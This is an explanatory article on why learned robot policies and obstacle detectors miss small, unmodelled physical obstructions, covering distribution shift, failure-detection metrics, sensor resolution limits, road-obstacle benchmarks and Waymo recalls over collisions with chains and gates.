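# Out-of-distribution detection in robots, and why learned policies miss unmodelled physical obstructions

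## Learned robot policies and what counts as out-of-distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in robotics is the problem of recognising, while a robot works, that conditions differ from those that generated its training data. The term comes from machine learning, where engineers fit a model to a sample of data and rely on it for new data that resembles the sample. The model still produces an output for data that does not resemble the sample, and there may be no indication that the output is useless. In software that sorts photographs, the result is a wrong label, but a robot turns the output into motion and may break a plate or crush a finger.

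Unmodelled obstructions are among the hardest out-of-distribution cases to detect. They are physical objects that block or deflect a robot but appear in neither its training data nor its model of the scene. Many are small, such as a loose screw, a bead of dried glue, or a cable tie left on a rail. Such an object can stop an arm while changing only a few pixels of the camera image.

### From picture to motion

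A policy is the function that turns a robot's recent observations into its next actions. On a traditional factory line an engineer programs that function by hand. A learned policy is a neural network that engineers fit to data instead. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write it as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}].$$

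The observation $o_t$ consists of images $I_t$ from one or more cameras, a natural-language instruction $\ell_t$, and proprioception $q_t$, the robot's sensing of its own body. Proprioception can include joint positions, velocities, motor currents and torques, but the formula doesn't specify which of these a given policy receives. A policy that receives only joint positions has no direct measurement of force. The output $A_t$ is an action chunk, a short sequence of $H$ future actions that the network predicts at once.

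The robot runs this function in a loop. Its software reads the cameras and joint sensors, the network computes a chunk, and a lower-level controller drives the motors through the first part of the chunk before the software takes new readings. Kadam and Parsa collect the speeds that developers report. GR00T N1, a humanoid model from the chip maker NVIDIA, takes 63.9 milliseconds to compute 16 actions. $\pi_0$, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that is named after the symbol for a policy, takes 73 milliseconds per chunk and sends the robot up to 50 commands a second.

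A robot that waits for each new chunk halts between chunks, so several systems compute the next chunk while the current one runs. One such method, real-time chunking, does not change the actions that the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready, and fills in the rest so that the two chunks join smoothly. For a fraction of a second, the arm therefore moves on an observation that predates whatever has just happened. Most of the policies in the survey also use only the current time step. Long histories take a lot of computation to process, and a policy trained on them can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the right action. A policy without memory gets much the same input in the fifth second of pushing against a stuck object as in the first.

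*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two hypothetical robots. The first is a delivery drone with a modular design. A perception module estimates where the drone and its surroundings are, a prediction module forecasts how other things will move, a planner chooses a route, and low-level controllers spin the propellers. The second is a household manipulator with an end-to-end design, in which one network takes in observations and outputs actions. Engineers can inspect a modular system's intermediate results, such as the estimated position of an obstacle. An end-to-end policy produces fewer of these, but its designers don't have to specify in advance everything that matters about a task such as folding a shirt.

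The contrast is less sharp in practice. Kadam and Parsa note that end-to-end manipulation policies usually output target poses for the gripper, and a separate controller executes them. That controller has both the commanded position and the position the joints reached, so it is a useful place to check for problems.

### How the policy gets its data

In imitation learning, a person steers the robot through a task many times while software records observations and actions, and engineers then fit the network to reproduce the actions. For a network $f_\theta$ that outputs a single chunk, a simple version of the fit is

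$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_\theta(o_i) - A_i \rVert_1,$$

which makes the total absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated actions as small as possible. Fifty demonstrations per task is a common number. The sum runs over recorded moments only. Away from them, nothing in the fit constrains the output directly, and the robot gets whatever the network's interpolation happens to produce.

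Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a score. The policy tries actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This takes many attempts, so engineers often run it in a physics simulator, particularly for walking robots and humanoids. Walking suits simulation better than handling objects does because "the floor doesn't do anything", as the robotics executive Brian Machado put it (quoted in Understanding AI, 2026). A simulator contains only the friction, masses and shapes that someone put into it, so an obstruction the programmer left out never appears in training, however long it runs. Reinforcement learning can also use real attempts. Kadam and Parsa describe one such method, RECAP, which combines demonstrations, the robot's own runs and expert corrections, and which roughly halved the failure rate on its hardest tasks.

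Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are the current large-scale form of learned policy. Engineers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, trained on images and text from the web, and training it further to output robot actions. The first, RT-2, appeared in 2023. Most recent ones have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and $\pi_0$ was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. A VLA learns the names and appearances of many objects from the web data, but much less about contact and force. Kadam and Parsa argue in their survey that robot actions are a VLA's only training signal about physics.

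*LM-X* (August 2026) compares three learned policies on seven real-world tasks across four robots, with 20 attempts per task. The paper's own model succeeded in 73.5% of attempts, and the other two in 50.7% and 36.4%. Success rates are higher in easier conditions. *Beyond Data Scaling* (August 2026) reported 92.5% for its own model on short single-arm tasks in familiar settings.

Policies score higher on simulated benchmarks, but those scores deserve less trust. Several models exceed 97% on LIBERO, the most widely reported simulated benchmark. Kadam and Parsa cite a follow-up test in which two policies that had scored above 90% fell to 0% when the objects were moved slightly from their training positions.

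### A tray, a rack and a screw

To illustrate the definitions, suppose a robot arm slides a metal tray into a rack along two runners while a fixed camera films from 1.5 m away. The arm's policy was trained by imitation learning on 120 demonstrations, all with clean runners. A screw then works loose, and its head sticks out 3 mm from one runner, halfway along. The arm picks up and aligns the tray as usual, then pushes.

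Two words need separating here. The state $s_t$ is how the world is: the position of the tray, the friction of the metal, the height of the screw. The observation $o_t$ is what the sensors report of it. One can write $o_t = h(s_t)$, where $h$ stands for the whole chain of lens, sensor chip and joint encoders (leaving out noise). This function discards most of the world, so many states give the same observation. At 1.5 m a 3 mm screw head barely registers, and before the tray touches it

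$$h(s^{\text{clean}}) \approx h(s^{\text{screw}}).$$

A policy takes $h(s)$ as its input, so it computes practically the same actions in both states. Any monitor that uses the same observation also produces practically the same output. A larger network would not help, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the states apart. Moving the camera might help, since that changes $h$. The argument applies only to this camera in this position and doesn't rule out detecting screws by other means.

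### Which distribution has shifted

"OOD" needs a noun after it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the machine-learning side, defines the task as detecting test samples from a distribution other than the training distribution, and leaves it to the application to fix which distribution that is. Sinha and colleagues complain that writers on the subject often leave the definition implicit, and they supply one. Suppose the training data are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ from a distribution $P_{\text{train}}$, and the model later meets pairs from $P_{\text{test}}$. A distributional shift has occurred when $P_{\text{test}}$ differs from $P_{\text{train}}$, and the data from $P_{\text{test}}$ are then OOD. A joint density factors in two ways,

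$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y),$$

and the kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Sinha and colleagues' example is a drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. For the tray robot, $x$ is the picture and $y$ is the correct action. A new tablecloth under the rack changes the pictures but not the correct push.

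Label shift is a change in $p(y)$ while $p(x \mid y)$ stays fixed, as when engineers deploy a pedestrian detector in a country with more pedestrians. The tray robot would encounter label shift in a kitchen that mostly uses the top shelf, where high pushes are more common but the scenes that require them look the same.

Concept shift is a change in the process that generates the data, so that the relation between $x$ and $y$ no longer holds. It can happen gradually, as when a drone's motors wear and a learned model of its flight becomes less accurate. It can also happen suddenly, when "important unobserved features change between train and test", as Sinha and colleagues put it.

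The screw is an important unobserved feature. Let $x$ be the tray's position together with the commanded push, and $y$ the tray's position a moment later. In every demonstration a 5 mm push moved the tray 5 mm, but at the screw the same push does not move it. This means $p(y \mid x)$ has changed, so the dynamics are OOD. The state is also OOD, because no demonstration contained a protruding screw. The picture, however, looks like those in the training set. If $x$ is instead the picture and $y$ the correct action, $p(x)$ has hardly changed, but the correct action for that picture has changed from "push" to "stop".

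Contact only partly changes this. Once the tray jams, the camera records it halfway into the rack, a position every demonstration passed through, so each frame is still in-distribution. But no demonstration contains forty such frames in a row while the arm keeps pushing, so the sequence of images is OOD. The joint torques have probably left their usual range too. If the tray tilts far enough, single images also become unusual. Whether a monitor can detect any of this depends on whether it takes single images, image sequences or joint torques as input.

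### Where a given model is competent

Sinha and colleagues offer a second view of the problem, which they call functional uncertainty. It concerns where a particular model $f$ makes predictions that deserve confidence, rather than how distributions differ. A model can perform poorly without any distribution shift, on rare inputs that its finite training set barely covered, and it can perform well on inputs far from its training data. Competence also depends on what the model is used for, so the right measure of a drone's vision model may be how well the drone lands.

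Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give this idea a formula. If $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer for input $x$, the scope of a model is

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

and a perfect monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside it. They prefer this to OOD because the edge of a training distribution is so hard to locate. In one of their illustrations, an image classifier is right on 93.7% of its test pictures, on 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness, and on 55.2% and 37.9% after stronger ones. At which step did the pictures become OOD? Nobody can say without picking a threshold by taste. Whether the classifier was right on a given picture has a definite answer.

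That definition seems persuasive for image classification, but the screw is a problem for it because it assumes one true answer per input. With the same picture, the correct action is to push if the runner is clean and to stop if it is obstructed, so no function $\Omega$ of the picture exists. One can repair the definition by making the scope a set of states instead of a set of observations, which correctly places the screw outside the policy's scope. But a monitor has only the sensors and cannot look up the state.

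In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in aviation, using the test case of finding a runway in an image during landing. They distinguish three jobs for a monitor: checking that the system is within its specified operating conditions, checking that inputs resemble the training data, and checking for signs that the model itself is going wrong. They concede that some failures come from faults that the model's input cannot represent. If the rack's specification requires clear runners, the screw violates it even though the image appears to comply.

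Sinha and colleagues propose judging the robot rather than the model, which they call the system-level view. Much machine-learning research measures how a model's accuracy falls on separate, independently drawn test inputs. A robot's inputs, however, follow one another in time and depend partly on its own actions. Some of its errors also matter more than others. For example, a drone will probably be fine if it fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed, but may not be if it fails to detect a nearby tree. A robot must also always do something next, even when a monitor reports that a component has become unreliable, so the monitor is of little use without a fallback.

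Sinha and colleagues observe that methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on OOD inputs generally apply only to covariate shift. The screw is a concept shift, so those methods address the wrong factor. The same paper proposes using the whole robot, including sensors that the learned model never uses. The arm's motor current rises when it pushes against something, and its controller records how far the tray lags behind its command. Neither measurement needs the camera. The robot can also act to limit the damage. For example, a drone can avoid aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data, and an arm can push slowly near the end of a slot.

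### Neighbouring ideas

Several other terms turn up in the same discussions, and people often use them as if they meant OOD.

An anomaly, or outlier, is a data point that differs markedly from the others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an anomaly may come from a sparse region of the training distribution, without any shift. If the operator's sleeve crossed the picture in one of the 120 demonstrations and a sleeve crosses it again in use, the new picture is an anomaly but still comes from the training distribution. By contrast, if the tablecloth stays for a month, every picture from that month is OOD relative to the training data, but none stands out from the rest. These terms are used loosely, and Sinha and colleagues prefer "anomaly detection" for much of what others call OOD detection, because many of the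 methods never model the training distribution.

A sensor fault is a defect in the measuring, while the screw is a change in the thing measured. Guérin and colleagues list sensor failure among the causes of covariate shift. A greasy thumbprint on the lens, for example, would make every picture unusual even though the runner is clear and the tray slides in normally. The observation would be OOD and the rest of the world would not, which is the reverse of the screw case. A sensor fault can also produce ordinary images, as when a camera freezes and keeps sending the last good frame.

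Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, given limited data. Engineers often estimate it by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. For a model whose parameters $\Theta$ are themselves uncertain, total uncertainty about the output $Y$ splits into two terms:

$$\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big] + \mathcal{I}(Y; \Theta).$$

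Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of spread. The first term on the right is the variability that would remain even if we knew the parameters. The second is the epistemic part, which measures how much the answer depends on the choice of parameters. Li and colleagues object to using it as a test for OOD because it shrinks towards zero as training data grows and the parameters settle, even though inputs from other distributions still exist.

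The tray example shows how much the two ideas can differ. If five networks are trained on ten thousand clean demonstrations and then given an image of the tray halfway along the runner, all five will output "push" with near-perfect agreement, because that view appeared in every demonstration. Their agreement is good evidence that the image is familiar, but not that the runner is clear.

### Four runs

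The remaining confusion, between OOD and task failure, matters most to anyone building an alarm. A failure detector predicts or reports that the task is failing, whether or not the input is novel. Four runs of the tray robot show how it differs from a detector of novel images.

| Scene | Outcome | What happens | Novel image? | Should a failure detector raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Success | An ordinary run | No | No |
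| Novel | Success | A new tablecloth lies under the rack | Yes | No |
| Familiar | Failure | The gripper closes slightly off the tray's edge and the tray slips | No | Yes |
| Novel | Failure | A towel hangs over the rack and the tray drags it in | Yes | Yes |

The two columns agree on the ordinary run and the towel run, so either kind of detector would work for those. They disagree on the tablecloth run and the missed grasp, both of which have real-world counterparts.

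Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, built a test bench for about $1,050 from a small hobby arm, two cameras and a photographer's light box. They trained seven policies on the same 500 demonstrations and tested them on familiar scenes and on scenes with new colours, shapes or instructions. The best policy was $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$. According to the published table, it succeeded in 22 of 40 familiar runs and 14 of 40 novel ones on the eight tasks that had both versions. It did worse on novel scenes, but novelty does not explain its 18 failures on familiar ones. The paper attributes many of the failures with rigid blocks to inaccurate grasps that let the block slip or shift.

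In a case similar to the tablecloth, $\pi_{0.5}$ put the bread on a plate whose colour was absent from the demonstrations in five out of five runs, compared with four out of five for familiar plates. Five runs are too few to interpret the difference, but they show that an input can be novel without causing the policy to fail.

Another of their tasks shows why one has to specify which variable is OOD. The robot must press a button a given number of times. The demonstrations covered one and three presses, and the novel version asked for two, four or five. The instruction was therefore OOD, even though the button and table could look the same as in the demonstrations. All seven policies failed every run with a novel count. Even with familiar counts, no policy succeeded in more than one in five runs, so the novelty explains only part of the failure.

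Work on failure detectors also suggests that unfamiliar observations do not always lead to failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) observes that recent imitation policies often handle brief, mild novelty, but that several OOD observations in a row are likely to produce compounding errors from which the policy cannot recover. A single odd frame is therefore weaker evidence of failure than a run of them. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), a detector calibrated on familiar successes raised alarms on runs that went on to succeed when real robots started from unfamiliar positions. The paper suggests that the robots completed these runs less competently than the familiar ones.

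Among published failures in ordinary-looking scenes, tight insertion is the closest to the screw case. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) reports that when a robot inserts a part into a tight hole, success and failure may look only slightly different in the image. Detectors that reconstruct the image and measure the error often missed those failures.

The policy fails in the scene with the screw, which counts as novel if the table classifies scenes by state but familiar if it classifies them by image. The table therefore has to be redrawn for each variable. Testing an image novelty detector only on tablecloths and towels won't reveal this.

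### Counting alarms

Two rates describe how well a failure detector does. The true-positive rate is the share of failing runs that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of successful runs that raise one:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{failing runs with an alarm}}{\text{all failing runs}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{successful runs with an alarm}}{\text{all successful runs}}.$$

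Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A more sensitive threshold catches more failures but also raises false alarms on more good runs. The true-positive rate and false-positive rate therefore mean little on their own. For example, a detector that raises an alarm on every run has a true-positive rate of 100% but is useless. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUROC) is 1 for perfect separation of failures from good runs and 0.5 for random guessing.

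Papers on OOD detection usually count novel inputs as positives, but a failure detector has to count failing runs. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the tray robot makes 200 runs. It succeeds in 150 runs with a familiar scene and 30 with a new tablecloth. Eight runs fail through a missed grasp in a familiar scene, four fail on the screw, and eight fail with a towel over the rack. A perfect detector of novel images would raise an alarm only on the 30 tablecloth runs and the 8 towel runs. It would get a perfect score for OOD detection, but as a failure detector it would catch 8 of 20 failures, a true-positive rate of 40%, and none of the four screw failures. It would also raise false alarms on 30 of the 180 successful runs, a false-positive rate of about 17%.

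Guérin and colleagues measured how well a perfect OOD detector would pick out the errors of real image classifiers, using 27 collections of OOD images and two types of network. They concluded that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by OOD performance does not identify the one that best catches errors. Their exact figures do not carry over to robots, because classifiers involve no motion or contact. But the mismatch between detecting OOD inputs and detecting errors is at least as large for a robot, which can also fail in ways that do not change the image.

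Neither rate measures how quickly the alarm came. An alarm one second after the tray touches the screw and an alarm after the arm has bent the runner both count as true positives. A comparison of detectors for this kind of work therefore also needs to include the delay between contact and alarm.

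## How small, thin and hidden objects drop out of sensor data

A robot can miss an obstruction at any of four points between the object and the motors. The sensor may receive no usable signal, as when a lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, fires through a clean pane of glass and records the wall behind it. Processing may discard the signal, for example when a filter deletes everything below a set height. The robot may keep the signal but class it as background, for example by treating the few lidar points from a chain across a road as part of the road. Or the robot may recognise an object but wrongly predict its physical effect. For example, a robot mower can correctly identify long grass, expect it to bend, and drive into a rock hidden in the grass.

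These failures need different fixes. A sharper camera would not help the mower, and training a classifier on more pictures of glass would not make the pane reflect more laser light back to the sensor.

### Less than one pixel

The screw on the tray robot's runner shows how quickly resolution runs out. Suppose the camera, 1.5 m away, produces images 640 pixels wide and covers a horizontal angle of 70 degrees. At that distance one pixel covers

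$$\frac{2 \times 1.5\ \text{m} \times \tan 35^\circ}{640} \approx 3.3\ \text{mm}.$$

The screw head sticks out 3 mm, so seen from the side it spans about 0.9 of a pixel. Many vision networks take smaller images than the camera produces, often 224 pixels wide. At that width, each pixel covers 9.4 mm and the screw head spans about 0.3 of a pixel.

A pixel records one average brightness, so an object smaller than a pixel shows up only as a faint change in that average. If the visible part of the head is 3 mm wide and 3 mm high, it covers about a tenth of the area of a pixel in the shrunken image. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a head 50 levels brighter than the runner would raise that pixel by about 5 levels. A scratch or a reflection can easily cause the same change.

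The lens and sensor chip cause part of this loss, and the software causes the rest by shrinking the image of the whole scene. An engineer can avoid the software loss by cropping the full-resolution image to the runner instead. But each pixel in a crop from one frame still covers 3.3 mm, and finer detail requires a closer camera, a longer lens or a better chip.

### Depth noise and the gaps between beams

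A screw head is a bump, so a depth camera might seem a better tool for finding it. Many depth cameras are stereo cameras, with two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted, which is called the disparity $d$. With a focal length $f$ in pixels and a distance $B$ between the lenses (the baseline), the depth is $Z = fB/d$. Differentiating this gives the depth error that results from a small disparity error $\delta d$:

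$$\delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2\,\delta d}{fB}.$$

The 70-degree camera has a focal length of $320/\tan 35^\circ \approx 457$ pixels. With lenses 5 cm apart and a disparity error of a tenth of a pixel,

$$\delta Z \approx \frac{(1.5\ \text{m})^2 \times 0.1}{457 \times 0.05\ \text{m}} \approx 10\ \text{mm}.$$

If this camera looked straight down on the runner, the screw would be a 3 mm bump in depth readings that are typically off by 10 mm. Averaging could reduce the error to 1 mm, but it would take about a hundred independent readings of the same spot. Successive frames may not be independent, because stereo software matches small patches rather than single points and can blend the screw into the surrounding metal the same way in each frame.

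Distance is the easiest term to change, and depth error grows with its square. At 0.5 m, the same camera has a depth error of about 1.1 mm, and each pixel also covers about 1.1 mm. A brief close-up look could therefore be enough to detect the screw with either kind of measurement.

Lidar has a different weakness. As Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, note, laser and radar sensors measure the distance to each point accurately but typically have low resolution. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between them at 30 m is

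$$30\ \text{m} \times 0.2 \times \frac{\pi}{180} \approx 10\ \text{cm}.$$

A level chain 1 cm thick could hang between two rows of beams and return nothing from that scan. Real beams have some width, and a moving vehicle sweeps them over new places, so a later scan may well hit the chain, though it may return only a few points. At 1.5 m the gaps shrink to about 5 mm, which is still wider than the part of the screw that sticks out.

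### Glass, and the robot's own arm

Even a large object can return no useful sensor data. *SAFARI* (2026) describes a robot that searches roads and industrial tank sites for hazards. It lists transparency, background contrast, illumination and lens flare as factors that affect detection even when an object looks big enough in the image.

The same robot can mistake a missing signal for clear ground. It keeps a map divided into cells and counts an observation that detects nothing as evidence that a cell is clear. The weight of that evidence depends on the range and on the size of hazard the operators expect. In two otherwise identical road missions, the run that assumed larger hazards had a 21.4% shorter path and took 23% less time, because the robot accepted empty observations from farther away and had less to check. *SAFARI* acknowledges that the map gives some weight to empty observations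 even at ranges where the robot rarely detects small objects, and that choosing a small expected size offers no guarantee.

The tray robot also blocks its own view, and tends to hide the place where the tray is about to get stuck. A gripper 8 cm wide, halfway between the camera and the rack, hides a 16 cm strip of the rack. The tray covers more of the runner as it slides in, and a camera on the wrist would mostly film the tray.

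The arm and tray hid much the same part of the runner in the 120 demonstrations, so this kind of occlusion is normal in the training data. The camera may have had a clear view of the runner a few seconds earlier, but a policy that uses only the current time step cannot use that frame. A separate check could photograph the runner before the arm moves in, but it would face the resolution limits above.

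### What the software deletes

Obstacle-detection software often discards small objects on purpose, because real surfaces have many harmless ones. *Depth and Image Fusion for Road Obstacle Detection Using Stereo Camera* (2025) found that its image-based stage could raise false alarms when the target object appeared about as large as cracks and spots on the road. Operators who run such a system all day will be tempted to ignore objects of that size.

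Obstacle detectors can drop small objects by requiring a minimum height. Pinggera and colleagues tested an older method that compares pairs of 3-D points and marks one as an obstacle if it rises steeply enough above the other and by at least a set height. If a robot arm used a similar filter set to 1 cm, it would delete a screw less than 1 cm high even if its depth sensor were perfect.

Other filters exclude poor data. Pinggera and colleagues' own method gives no decision for image patches with too little texture, which could include a smooth, evenly painted object. *LOGOS* (Ming, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a lidar system that models the road surface from small windows of points and skips any window with too few. Both choices are reasonable, since a guess from bad data may be worse than none, but they become dangerous if another part of the robot treats "no decision" as "clear".

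By the usual measures, a size filter can be well worth using. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) evaluated detectors that mark obstacle pixels in road images. By default, its test software deletes any marked region smaller than 50 pixels. For the best detector of the time, this cut false regions from 758 to 158, while missed obstacles stayed at 177 out of 388. However, the smallest real obstacle in the images covers 18 pixels, so the filter would delete even a perfect outline of it. Missed obstacles presumably stayed at 177 because the detector seldom found such small ones anyway.

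### What the classifier calls road

An object that gets past the filters can still be mislabelled. Ming and colleagues report that networks that classify lidar points tend to label kerbs, small rocks and shallow potholes as ground. Such objects return few points and resemble natural unevenness in the road, and many types are rare in training data.

The alternative is to model the road surface and measure how far each point lies above or below it. This doesn't require identifying the object, but the result depends on the road model. A single flat plane makes every rise in a bumpy mining track look like an obstacle. A grid with one height per cell follows the bumps better, but it becomes unreliable where few points land in a cell. *LOGOS* uses overlapping flat patches that blend into a continuous surface, and labels a point as an obstacle if it is far enough from that surface. The threshold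 still has to be larger than the roughness of the road, so objects smaller than that roughness are treated as part of the road.

Camera-based detectors can also miss familiar objects. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that many of these detectors look for unusual texture, so they overlook things that belong in a street scene but not in the driving lane, such as a traffic cone that would be harmless at the roadside. To teach a network the difference, Mu and colleagues made a training set of more than 6,000 images by cutting ordinary objects out of street scenes and pasting them onto the road. The screw would probably be a similar case at higher resolution, because its material and colour could match the screws that hold the rack together and only its position would be wrong.

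### What road benchmarks measure

Road driving has the best public measurements of small-obstacle detection, because researchers have collected images of lost cargo and debris for about a decade. *Lost and Found*, an early collection by Pinggera and colleagues, contains 112 stereo video sequences from 13 street scenes, with 37 types of obstacle and labels on 2,104 frames. The test recordings come from different places than the training recordings and include nine objects that do not appear in training.

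The detector built by Pinggera and colleagues tests whether a roughly horizontal or a roughly upright surface better explains the two camera views of each image patch. It detected objects as low as 5 cm at 20 m. The cameras had a focal length of 2,300 pixels and a baseline of 21 cm, so a 5 cm object at that distance is nearly 6 pixels high. A disparity error of 0.1 pixel would cause a depth error of about 8 cm there, which suggests why it helps to test whole patches instead of relying on individual depth points. In their tests, two methods that started from precomputed depth missed distant objects on a bumpy road.

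The 5 cm figure was achieved under favourable conditions and shouldn't be read as a general detection limit. When obstacles of all sizes were weighted equally, the best methods covered only about 40% of an obstacle's pixels on average, at three false detections per frame. All the methods missed a piece of square timber because it lay so low. The paper also excluded objects under 5 cm high from its results as non-hazardous. That is sensible for a car, but it leaves out the whole range of heights that matters to an arm with a tray.

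*SegmentMeIfYouCan* followed in 2021 with more varied scenes. Its obstacle track, RoadObstacle21, has 327 test images with 388 obstacles of 31 types, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Some images show gravel, wet asphalt or snow. Obstacles make up 0.12% of all pixels. Chan and colleagues keep the labels private so that nobody can tune a detector to them.

Two measures are standard on these benchmarks. Average precision (AP) summarises how reliably a detector ranks obstacle pixels above ordinary ones, with 100% meaning a perfect ranking. FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector wrongly marks as obstacles when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. This false-positive rate counts pixels rather than runs.

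In 2021 the best method on the obstacle track had an AP of 85.1% and an FPR95 of 0.8%. In a 2026 comparison by Mu and colleagues, MultiShiftSeg had the highest AP, at 95.29%, and OoDDINO had the lowest FPR95, at 0.05%. Mu and colleagues' own detector reached 90.61% and 0.07%. The improvement is large, but in a two-megapixel image where the road takes up 39% of the pixels, an FPR95 of 0.07% still means about 570 falsely marked pixels, while the smallest obstacle in the benchmark covers 18.

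The ranking also depends on the images. Mu and colleagues list results for five methods on both RoadObstacle21 and a relabelled part of *Lost and Found* that belongs to another benchmark, Fishyscapes:

| Method | AP on RoadObstacle21 (%) | AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.30 | 46.04 |
| UNO | 93.20 | 74.80 |
| RbA | 91.80 | 70.81 |
| LARAD | 90.61 | 77.81 |
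| PixOOD | 88.90 | 93.55 |

PixOOD scores lowest of the five on one set and highest, by a wide margin, on the other. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's lower score on the second set to the many very small, isolated obstacles there, which a detector that relies on the layout of the scene tends to miss. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the average obstacle in the Fishyscapes validation images covers 0.13% of the picture by Chan and colleagues' count, slightly more than the 0.10% in RoadObstacle21. The Fishyscapes labels also cover much more ordinary scenery, which gives a detector more chances to raise false alarms.

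Both standard measures count pixels, so large obstacles dominate them. The largest obstacle in RoadObstacle21 covers 77,435 pixels, as many as 4,300 of the smallest combined. A detector can catch 95% of the obstacle pixels and still miss many of the obstacles. Chan and colleagues therefore also score each obstacle separately. Under a strict rule that the marked region must overlap the obstacle by more than half, the method with 85.1% AP missed 177 of the 388 obstacles. With the threshold lowered to a quarter, it missed 136.

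When the obstacles were sorted by size into eight groups with equal numbers in each, overlap generally rose with size. Many of the smallest obstacles were missed entirely, with no pixels marked.

More recent object-level scores are better but remain well below the pixel-level ones. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an object-level F1 score of 70.1% on RoadObstacle21, compared with 54.2% for the best method of 2021. This score accounts for both missed obstacles and false detections. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) found that very small obstacles were frequent in all the datasets it compared.

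Railway tests show how much detection declines with distance. *SynRailObs* (2025) tested four object detectors on obstacles near a track. The best detector's mean average precision fell from 74.2% at up to 15 m to 48.1% at 60 to 75 m. For the detector that was weakest at long range, it fell from 69.3% to 41.7%. At 70 m the obstacles appeared smaller than 20 pixels. According to the paper, its dataset contains few such distant obstacles, so some of the drop may come from a lack of examples rather than the obstacles' small size in the image.

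Lidar results are much weaker than camera results. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) introduced a set of driving recordings with labelled unusual objects, such as buckets and chairs, and reported a significant gap between camera and lidar methods. These objects are hard to detect with lidar because so few points lie on them. In the 1,960 scans that *ReinSeg* (2026) used from this set, they accounted for 87,499 of 193,879,969 points, or about 45 of the 99,000 points in an average scan.

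AUROC is a poor guide when the points to be found are very rare. One baseline for the same recordings is an ensemble, which compares the outputs of several networks. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the ensemble had an AUROC of 90.93% but an AP of 6.94%. Its FPR95 was 37.34%, so on an average scan it would mark about 37,000 ordinary points in order to catch 43 of the 45 unusual ones.

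Cameras can lose their advantage in poor light. Chan and colleagues ran their camera-based detectors on another dataset, designed for cameras and lidar together, in which many obstacles are barely visible in the images. The best detector missed 1,100 of 1,203 obstacles, even with the lenient overlap threshold.

### Gates, chains and standing water

RoadObstacle21 contains objects surrounded by road. A gate or chain spans the road, so a good score on that benchmark is weak evidence that a detector would find one.

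Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly hit this kind of barrier. In May 2025, Waymo submitted *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The report covers 1,212 vehicles with driving software older than the release of 7 November 2024. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024 and asked about seven collisions with chains or gates since December 2022. Waymo later told the regulator about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the 16 collisions caused an injury.

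Waymo left the form's field for the cause as "not reported". Its description of the defect attributes the collisions either to how the software detected the object or to how it responded to the detection. That wording would cover both a chain that the software classed as background and one that it recognised but handled badly. The form does not break the collisions down between detection and response, or mention the gaps between lidar beams.

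The remedy was a software update, which Waymo installed in all the vehicles between 7 November and 26 December 2024. Waymo decided on a recall on 1 May 2025, after all the vehicles had been updated, and described the recall as meeting its reporting obligations. According to the form, the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, but the form includes no figure for the reduction and no mileage from which to calculate a rate. The last collision on the list happened during the rollout, and the form does not identify the software version that the vehicle was running.

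A later Waymo recall is a clearer example of a hazard that the robot detected but handled wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, yet fail to stop. Better detection alone would not fix that, because the software must also account for what standing water can do to a car.

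The mower in long grass has a harder problem, because grass with a rock in it looks the same as grass without one. Its designers can still allow for hidden objects by making the mower move slowly enough to survive hitting one and stop when it detects resistance.

All of these hazards can occur without a broken part. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) calls for manufacturers to remove unreasonable risk from systems that work as built but whose specification or performance is insufficient for the situation. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor. Both standards apply to road vehicles, so neither covers the tray robot.

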